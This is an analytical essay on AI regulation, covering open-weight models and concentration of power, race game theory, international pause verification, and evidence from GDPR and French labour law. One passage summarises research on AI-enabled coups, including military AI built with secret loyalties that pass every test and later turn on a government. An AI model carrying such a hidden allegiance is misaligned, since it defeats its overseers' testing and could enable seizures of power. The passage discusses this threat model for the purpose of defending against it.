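A company can't cut off, reprice or monitor a model that people run on their own machines. If many people can build and run capable AI, it is harder for any company to dominate them. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he went into AI policy partly because he worried that AI companies would become too powerful for the rest of society. He said that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us," and compared this to South Korea, where he estimated that about 30 families own the companies behind 60% of the economy.

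By the spring of 2026, Ball was putting more weight on the danger from governments. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an interview with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, he called open weights an "insurance policy". He expects governments to want control of AI, partly for legitimate national security reasons and partly because people could use it to challenge those in power. Anyone who buys AI from a company can lose access if a government pressures that company. Ball said foreign officials already feared that an American president might switch off public services that ran on American models.

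A law that bans or heavily burdens open weights removes this protection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that such a law would favor closed systems, and Stout thinks it would legally protect a few American companies from competition. Even Amodei agrees in part. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him saying that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition and do little for safety, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

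Open models are only months behind the best ones, so a leading company will struggle to charge high prices for anything much more than half a year old. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, placed it three to five months behind the leading closed models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. Hyperdensity, a newsletter, relays an estimate from Britain's official AI safety institute of a four-to-seven-month lag, at a fifth to a fiftieth of the price.

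But a free model still needs expensive computers to run. Amodei told Fortune that for this reason open models only partly counter the concentration of economic power. Lambert thought a hypothetical open model with two trillion parameters might cost $100,000 a day to run and would need experts to turn it into a useful product. Large companies can also release open models for their own advantage. Corrigan cites Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who has said he opened the company's Llama models to draw outside developers towards its products.

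When one group of companies loses power, that power may also just move to another group. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance among open models, while Chinese developers had gained. In July, Microsoft (2026) organised a letter defending open weights as a source of competition and of control for users. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories may well be right, but Nvidia sells chips and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, so all three can profit from an open model whoever made it.

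The main argument against open weights is about safety. As eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports, Amodei objects that developers can hardly apply safeguards to an open model or monitor its use, and can never take it back. Anthropic has never asked for a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but it wants safety tests. An open model can't pass the same test as a closed one, because anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Once all the most capable models have dangerous skills, requiring developers to show that those skills are under control amounts to a ban on open frontier models.

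Lambert thinks the safest arrangement is for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch up, so that society has time to prepare. In his view, strict rules would delay dangerous open models only slightly, and would lull people into thinking they no longer needed to prepare. His argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, since defenders can patch software within months, but weaker for biological weapons, where a defence might take years.

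Open models may also slow AI progress. In July 2026, after he had joined OpenAI, Ball called them "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees, arguing that cheap rivals cut the leading companies' profits, leaving them less to spend on the next model and making investors less willing to fund the rest. If so, banning open models to slow AI progress could instead speed it up, by protecting the income that pays for new frontier models. Stout doubts that free alternatives deter investment, and points out that the free operating system Linux became the foundation of much of the cloud industry.

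Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Ball said in the same post that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism". His new employer stands to lose from such models, but before he took the job he had told Lambert that a world where AI models became interchangeable commodities would be bleak.

### Powers that officials could abuse

A law that lets officials suspend training, or decide who may buy chips, will still be in force when somebody less trustworthy takes office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme danger, which is that a few people could use AI to seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and soldiers and civil servants can refuse. That check disappears if AI can do their work. A head of government could replace them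 with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems that passed every test and later turned against the government. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and designing weapons.

Some safety proposals would make exclusive access of that kind more likely. Belfield explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. Sharing control among several governments is a safeguard, but the partnership would leave no independent rival with comparable AI if its leaders abused their position. Belfield also suggests letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate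 the most advanced chips, but an official who controlled that permission could use it to punish a critic.

Davidson and his co-authors still want more official oversight of AI projects, and company executives are among the people they worry could seize power. They also recommend that auditors check models for secret loyalties, that developers share their most capable systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An audit for secret loyalties is a safety test, so a well-chosen safety rule can make a seizure of power harder.

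Governments can also pressure AI companies without a safety law. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* reports that Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million and that more than 300 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ball told Lambert that officials had threatened to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which would have cut it off from Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud. Ball also said the government had no power to do this.

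The dispute is a warning about new powers, but it also shows that voting down a safety bill leaves the government's existing powers in place. It is more useful to ask how tightly a bill limits the officials who will enforce it. A power that officials can use only on published criteria, that a company can challenge in court and that expires unless the legislature renews it is harder to abuse than a general authority to protect national security. Courts have sometimes enforced such limits. Stout notes that in 2020 they blocked parts of the American restrictions on TikTok because the emergency law behind them exempted informational materials. But court cases are slow, and a company without chips could go out of business before it won its case.

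### What safety rules leave as they were

Suppose three companies own every frontier model, and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. A new law cuts that to 1%. The law makes the public safer, as intended, but it doesn't reduce the concentration of power. The same three companies own the models, their shareholders collect the same profits, and their executives still decide who may use the technology and for what.

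People with very different politics worry that AI rules could fail to limit concentrated power. Wiblin, summarising Ball's views, warns that early rules could focus on AI escaping human control when the real problem turns out to be concentrated power. The AI Now Institute, which favours much stricter regulation than Ball does, worries that a federal law might require some basic disclosures but forbid states to go further, and so endorse the industry's existing conduct. Both suggest tools other than safety standards. Ball looks to open models, and AI Now wants strong antitrust enforcement.

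Antitrust law can change who owns and controls businesses and technology. Corrigan's main example is AT&T, which held a monopoly on American long-distance telephone calls and held back inventions such as the answering machine because they might hurt its business. In 1956 a settlement with the government made it license more than 7,800 patents for free and kept it out of other industries. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. For AI, Corrigan discusses separating the large companies' cloud businesses from their other operations, and banning the fees that make it expensive for customers to switch clouds.

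The AT&T remedy is harder to apply to AI, because forcing a company to share a model that can find security flaws in banks might endanger people, while sharing an answering machine patent doesn't. Stronger competition could also make AI advance faster, so anyone who wants both slower progress and less concentrated power may have to accept less of one to get more of the other. Some AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down together. This could reduce the pressure to race, but it could also strengthen the companies already ahead.

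Public compute would give researchers and small companies an alternative to the three big cloud providers. Corrigan describes a proposal for a cloud run entirely by the US government, which would compete with private clouds as the US Postal Service competes with FedEx. This cloud would help most with research and smaller models. It could support training frontier models only if the government spent on the scale of the largest companies, and the government would then hold a great deal of computing power itself.

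A less burdensome measure is to require companies to report how capable their unreleased models are, who may use them and what for. The public would then know how far ahead the insiders were. Reporting doesn't take power away from anyone, but legislators and rivals can't respond to an advantage they don't know about. The same reports would help an authority watching for accidents, so this is one of the few measures that address both accidents and concentrated power with little extra work.

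The Department of War dispute shows why limits on government use need to be in law. A private company's contract terms hindered the use of its models for domestic surveillance, but another supplier might have agreed to different terms. A statute could impose the same limit whichever company held the contract. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to set clear principles for their own use of advanced AI. Such rules constrain officials only while courts and legislatures are willing to enforce them, so it helps to pass them before officials depend on the technology.

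### Whether the gap will close by itself

Power might also spread without any law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that additional computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, so that models built on tiny budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They start from an established formula for how well a model predicts text:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

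Here *C* is training compute, adjusted for the quality of the methods, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. They compare a small developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold every year. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit equally from these improvements.

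With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and about 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader is spending more than $300 million on a run and the small developer still only $1,000, but the small developer's model has a perplexity only about 9% higher. The gap shrinks because the leader's loss is already close to the floor and can't fall much further.

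The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning with the best scores from models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The gap between the two had narrowed quickly. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap may even have been widening.

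The forecast depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that better methods reach everybody. If the leading companies keep their methods secret, the small developer loses much of the 2.8-fold yearly gain. The same happens if the best methods work well only in very large training runs, a possibility Davidson has raised. The formula also describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves. Developers now produce many of the most valuable skills in these ways. The steady slowdown that the formula predicts for the leader also doesn't match OpenAI's published figures, in which loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

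Small differences can also decide a contest. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a race, which a slightly faster runner wins nearly every time. A model slightly better at finding security flaws might have a similar advantage over a model defending against it. Having equally good models doesn't make two companies equally powerful, because a company with 100,000 times as many chips can run 100,000 times as many copies.

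Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which a few organisations have a large lead a "governance window". During it, a regulator can concentrate on a handful of companies, and those companies can work out safety procedures before everyone has similar models. If the gap closes, a compute threshold would miss many capable models, and limiting access to them would mean controlling data and research as well as compute, or monitoring far more people. But the leaders can also use the window to turn a temporary technical lead into chips, customers and political influence, which they would keep after other people's models had caught up.

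## What models of an AI race say about regulation

If a company with a temporary lead slows down, a rival might overtake it, so developers who would all prefer a slower pace can still end up racing. Game theorists study this by writing down what each player gains from every combination of choices. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

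### A race between two firms

The table below uses payoffs from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which two developers each choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development helps a developer win, but it brings a chance of a disaster that wipes out the developer's earnings. The table shows each developer's average earnings when that chance is 40%.

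| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 59, B 59 | A 5, B 73 |
| A cuts corners | A 73, B 5 | A 41, B 41 |

If B is careful, A earns 59 by being careful too and 73 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 5 by being careful and 41 by cutting corners too. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut corners and earn 41 although they could have had 59 each.

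Now suppose a government catches every firm that cuts corners and fines it 40 units. After the fine, cutting corners earns a firm 33 units against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, less than being careful would earn in either case. Both firms are therefore careful, neither pays the fine, and each is 18 units better off than it was without the law.

A fine of 20 would be less reliable. A firm would be careful if it expected its rival to be (59 against 53), but would still cut corners if it didn't (21 against 5). Detection matters just as much. If the authority catches one offence in four, a fine of 40 costs an offender only 10 on average. A firm gains 14 by cutting corners against a careful rival, so the race goes on as before. (A fine also has to be large next to what a company earns, which is why some laws set fines as a share of revenue.)

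A rule that binds only A doesn't end the race. A has to be careful, but B would get 73 by cutting corners and 59 by being careful, so B cuts corners and A gets 5.

The outcome also depends on the chance of disaster. With these payoffs, racing is the only equilibrium if that chance is below about 51%. Above 92%, both firms are careful without any law. In between, racing and caution are both stable outcomes, and each firm will be careful if it trusts the other to be. But if the chance of disaster is below about 13%, the firms earn more when both race than when both are careful, so neither would want a rule.

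### More teams, and better-informed ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity" *e* measures how much it minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster).

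Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

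*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If capability counts for twice as much (µ = 2), or if enmity is halved instead, two teams take full precautions because skimping no longer gains them enough. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of spreading power over AI more widely.

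The model's oddest result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, the risk in the same example rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to make up for it. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a lot, because the winner of a crowded race is then unlikely to be one of the weak, reckless teams. If everyone's capability is public, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that undercutting it is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

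This seems to be an argument against making AI companies publish what their models can do, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon a slow pace. Frontier companies watch each other and release new models several times a year, which looks much more like Fudenberg and Koh's game than Armstrong's. A law could also avoid most of the danger in Armstrong's game by having companies report to a regulator in confidence.

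Fudenberg and Koh also find three ranges of risk, similar to those in the payoff table. When the danger is low, firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up, purely to protect its profits. In the middle range, firms might do either. A rule there could do a lot of good without being very strict, since it only has to convince each firm that the other will slow down. Faster safety research makes a slow pace easier to sustain, but in the version of the model where danger grows steadily with AI's lead over safety, even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

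### When a safety rule does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when it helps to stop developers from taking risks. Its model is a race with many rounds. Developers share a modest benefit in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. An unsafe developer is *s* times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but runs a risk *p* of losing everything. It also earns nothing in any round when a monitor catches it. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, developers imitate those who earn more.

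When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach it *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. They do better as a group by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Left to themselves, however, they drift towards safety only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 reflects how much more unsafe developers can win. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Added across the two cases, the unsafe developer's winnings are three times the safe developer's.

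If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers act safely anyway, so a rule adds nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they race although all of them would gain from slowing down, so a rule helps. Below 33%, a rule only delays something worth having. With more developers, the range where a rule helps extends upwards, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

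When the finish is far away, enforcement can also do harm by lowering developers' average earnings. In Han and colleagues' figures, each round is worth 4 units, split between two developers, and precautions reduce each one's share by 1. Two safe developers therefore earn 1 each, while two unsafe developers earn 2 each, or 1.6 on average if the risk of disaster is 20%. Without monitoring, they take the risk. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching them in each round, imitation favours safety, and their average earnings fall from 1.6 to 1.

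This is the best formal case for the sceptics' worry that rules will block useful work, but it depends on who bears the losses from a disaster. In the example with a near finish, a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable because "welfare" means the developers' average earnings, and all they can lose is their winnings. Han and colleagues show that the near-finish thresholds don't change if the developers share the damage, but in their model nobody outside the race is hurt. If the public lost nine times as much as the developer in each disaster, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. Most people who want to slow AI think the public's losses would be far larger than that.

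### How much a common rule might slow things down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs spend half their compute on research, get through this period in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule common to all three labs, set to maximize their joint profits, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%.

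The difference comes from what each lab demands in return for waiting. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The winner's prize is a share π of the industry's value, set at one half, and κ, about 7.5%, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. For three labs, the total is about 8.3%. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because they count all of the danger and a delay that applies to everyone leaves each lab's odds unchanged.

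Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one lab slows to the pace of the rule, its rivals cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. From the same 75%, adding a fourth lab raises the risk to 81%, and removing one lowers it to 53%.

In Gan's model, publishing research has the opposite effect. If every lab shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This gives some support to Ball's description of open models as "decelerationist". But in practice, releases come late, companies keep much of their research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

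Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't mention speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, which follows almost directly from its terms. Gan also finds that if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would respond by racing faster, which would offset part of the benefit.

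These numbers are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes labs race at the assumed speed. The common rule is close to a halt, allowing only 0.06% of compute for research. It is that strict partly because the model leaves out what the public loses by waiting for better AI. If the rule could delay AI by no more than a year, the risk would fall only to 47%. Gan's conclusion that labs race faster than a common rule would allow holds even at a much lower starting risk. If that risk is 25%, the common rule cuts it to about 4%.

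### Weak rules and reluctant regulators

Some recent models account for the regulator's own budget and interests. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game between users, developers and regulators in which regulators bear a cost for strict regulation and earn a reward for catching an unsafe developer. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), regulators stop acting once the cost of oversight passes a certain level. That model is about misinformation, but the problem is likely to be worse for frontier AI, where the necessary experts are scarce and expensive. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators, because users can't otherwise know which to trust.

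A regulator's incentives can matter more than the size of the fine. Suppose a developer gains 14 units by cutting corners and faces a fine of 70, so it complies if the chance of an inspection is above 20%. Each inspection costs the regulator 2 units, and catching an offender earns it 20 in public credit. If fewer than one developer in ten is cutting corners, inspections cost more than they bring in, so the regulator cuts back, developers notice, and offences rise until they settle at around 10%. Doubling the fine would leave that rate unchanged and only let the regulator inspect half as often. To reduce offences, the legislature would have to make inspections cheaper, reward them better, or require a fixed number every year.

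A legal minimum can even make a developer less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, the first company sometimes does only what the law requires, even when it would have done more without the law. For instance, a company that would have chosen a safety level of 6 out of 10 with no law might choose 5 if the law sets a minimum of 5. A weak law meant as a first step can therefore do harm, although disclosure laws that set no safety minimum are less prone to this problem.

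Most of these models also assume that winning is worth far more than coming second. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the whole field for this, pointing out that AI companies can also share safety tests or agree to share exceptional profits. If the winner's prize in Gan's model is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs spend 8% of their compute on research instead of 50%, and the risk is 49%. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so the prize for a short lead may be fairly small, at least until AI research speeds up enough to make a few months decisive.

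None of the models compares a hurried rule with a careful one. Each takes the rule as given, and when Gan's common rule slows AI, that is because Gan assumed that every lab obeys it. The models can therefore show why a binding rule would be valuable, but whether companies would evade a real one has to be judged from the historical record.

### Rival states

If the players in the payoff table are two governments instead of two firms, a domestic law is like the rule that binds only A. This is Bessent's objection that America can't pause because China won't. On this view, if America paused alone, it would give up its lead and the danger would remain.

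The AI Futures Project replies that slowing AI progress in America would also slow it in China, which copies American models and methods. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped. America could use most of that year for safety work and speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if they raced to build a very powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards. The project accepts that slowing down alone would gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades.

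Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this reply into a model using the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the paper is not independent evidence for them. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. In the model, two rules the project has proposed, a ceiling on monthly risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, lower the risk from American AI but raise the risk for the world as a whole if China keeps racing. They slow America most towards the end, which lets China draw level just when AI is most dangerous. Requiring companies to reserve compute for customers spreads the delay more evenly.

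Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping safeguards is a mistake even if the contest with China is what matters. In his view, AI spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures published in 2025. He concludes that a country that gives up safety rules loses them permanently for an advantage that lasts months. He also argues that well-designed rules can help an industry, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

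Abiri's point is a better argument against abolishing safety rules than for slowing down, because if leads disappear within months, a country that slows down will soon be behind. The AI Futures Project's argument depends on America's lead lasting long enough to allow a pause, while Abiri's depends on the lead being too brief to be worth protecting. Both can be right only if the lead would shrink slowly while America paused but can't grow much while it races. That is possible if China depends heavily on copying, but it is a narrower claim than either of them makes.

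It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, accept models a year or two behind America's, and plan to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The same paper warns that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep telling the story.

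Even governments that distrust each other might pause AI development out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause, and calculates how bad losing control of AI must be before each state prefers to pause. That threshold depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is. Each government's choice depends on the harm it expects, so persuading officials in both countries that the danger is real could do as much to bring about a pause as a treaty's penalties.

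In the autumn of 2026 the American government sent mixed signals. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that Bessent made his remark about pausing on 8 September. Yet he was also due to lead the American delegation in talks with China about AI, which were meant to follow up a summit in May and prepare for President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later that month. (Another report denied that the AI discussion would take place.)

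### What two governments could verify

An agreement between rivals lasts only while each can detect cheating in time to respond. The AI Futures Project's plan for a joint pause from 2035 to 2040 relies mostly on things inspectors can see. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited facilities and would have to publish their research. Better methods are the hardest to check, because a researcher can develop an idea without a data centre.

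Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how such a deal can weaken even if nobody breaks it. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier. In the paper's example, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Once this time falls below about seven months, deterring a breach takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth.

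| Conditions | How long both sides have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

None of these comes close to five years, though the numbers are only illustrative, like those in Gan's other paper. Limiting the growth of computing power during the pause would address the problem directly. The AI Futures Project proposes a harsher arrangement, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", because chips that pile up during an agreement could make AI advance very fast if the agreement collapsed.

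One side may face more inspection than the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips and has built a system able to do almost all remote work. China, fearing what comes next, threatens war, and the two agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because the chips are there. American export controls on chips push the world towards this situation, which an American government might find very hard to accept.

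Governments would also need time to prepare. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that they won't take that time, and that a president will have to make the main decisions in an emergency, without years of earlier work on verification. The AI Futures Project thinks a hurried domestic pause would be fairly easy to enforce, but a hurried international one would be much cruder. Without inspectors and equipment that both sides trusted, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to prove it wasn't training anything.

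## What happened when other industries were regulated, some of them in haste

Game theorists can assume that companies obey a rule, but economists who study real industries have to measure what companies did, and they often find unintended side effects. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that these follow a pattern. In this account, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies and discourage experiment. Dickinson would leave most AI harms to existing general law on fraud, contracts and injuries. The best-measured cases give this view some support, but not enough to establish it.

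### Europe's privacy law and websites

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Its effects can't be blamed on haste, because the European Commission proposed it in 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and companies then had two years to prepare before enforcement began on 25 May 2018.

Websites hire outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and these vendors usually receive data about the visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied 27,303 popular websites, most with a largely European audience. They used software that posed as a visitor from France and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They ran it 14 times between late May and early December 2018.

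Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of 15%. Three-quarters of the cuts came in the first few days, so most sites had waited until the last moment despite two years of notice. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because of Google and Facebook. Concentration can rise even when the big vendors lose customers too. Suppose 80 sites use Google's tool and 20 use a small rival's, and each vendor loses five. Google's share rises from 80% to 83%, because it now has 75 of the remaining 90.

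By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall. They persisted only in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and the market was 6% more concentrated than before. The average site used 14.9 vendors in December. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline, and at that rate the average would have reached about 15.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of the rebound. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the resources to do their job. This explanation is hard to confirm because the law affected sites all over the world, which left Johnson and colleagues without an unaffected group for comparison. The law did little lasting damage to competition in this market, partly because it had little lasting effect of any kind. The case therefore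 weakens the complaint that regulation harms competition, but it supports the complaint that regulation has little effect.

A website owner worried about legal trouble may feel safer with a vendor that has a large legal department. Similarly, a hospital that is liable for the AI it uses might choose a model from one of the biggest companies, even if the law exempts small developers from every duty. The exemption would lower small developers' compliance costs but wouldn't reassure their customers.

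The markets for website vendors and frontier AI are otherwise quite different. Hundreds of vendors served these websites, a site could drop one in an afternoon, and anyone with the right software could see the change from outside. A regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps ten companies to watch instead of tens of thousands of websites, so neglect on this scale is less likely. But the regulator couldn't check what those companies were training by looking at their websites.

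### Europe's privacy law and apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a much more alarming result. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing every quarter, but the number jumped to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. The store lost about a third of its apps during 2018.

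The apps that vanished had few users, with about 3% of the market between them. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that developers never launched. After the law took effect, the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. Total use of new apps fell by 45% relative to the number of Android users, so the missing apps would apparently have been almost as popular, on average, as the ones that appeared. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, they would have given up on the bad ones, and total use would hardly have changed. Using a model of what users would have chosen, the researchers estimate that the benefit people get from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

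A 2022 critique from the University of Oxford offers another explanation for the disappearances. Google was cleaning up its store, removing outdated apps, clones and apps without a privacy policy. On one day in March, almost two months before the deadline, the store shrank by more than 116,000 apps. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop.

Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and concluded that the changes came too early or too late to matter. They also point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave in the quarter the law took effect (30% against 16%). But Google's clean-up was partly about privacy too, so this doesn't do much to separate its effect from the law's. Comparing countries doesn't help much either. In the year after the deadline, 42% of apps by European developers disappeared, compared with 38%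 to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India, so either the law or something else changed behaviour everywhere.

The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because new arrivals in Apple's store had also halved by late 2018. But a general slump in the app business could have caused the fall in both stores, so the 47% is best read as an upper estimate of the law's effect.

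An AI law could also prevent companies from being founded, and nobody could count them. This matters most for small developers with cheap, unpredictable projects, including safety research, and much less for the companies that build frontier models.

The law changed the apps themselves a little. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the law to about 44% after it, although the share was already falling.

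### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much stricter when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, and meet other requirements. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how regulation affects invention. They matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007.

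In France, the share of firms that patent rises steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it suddenly drops. Firms of that size might be unusual for some other reason, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test on 20,640 manufacturers that exported. Firms normally invent more when foreign demand for their products grows, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than others, apparently because they didn't want to reach 50.

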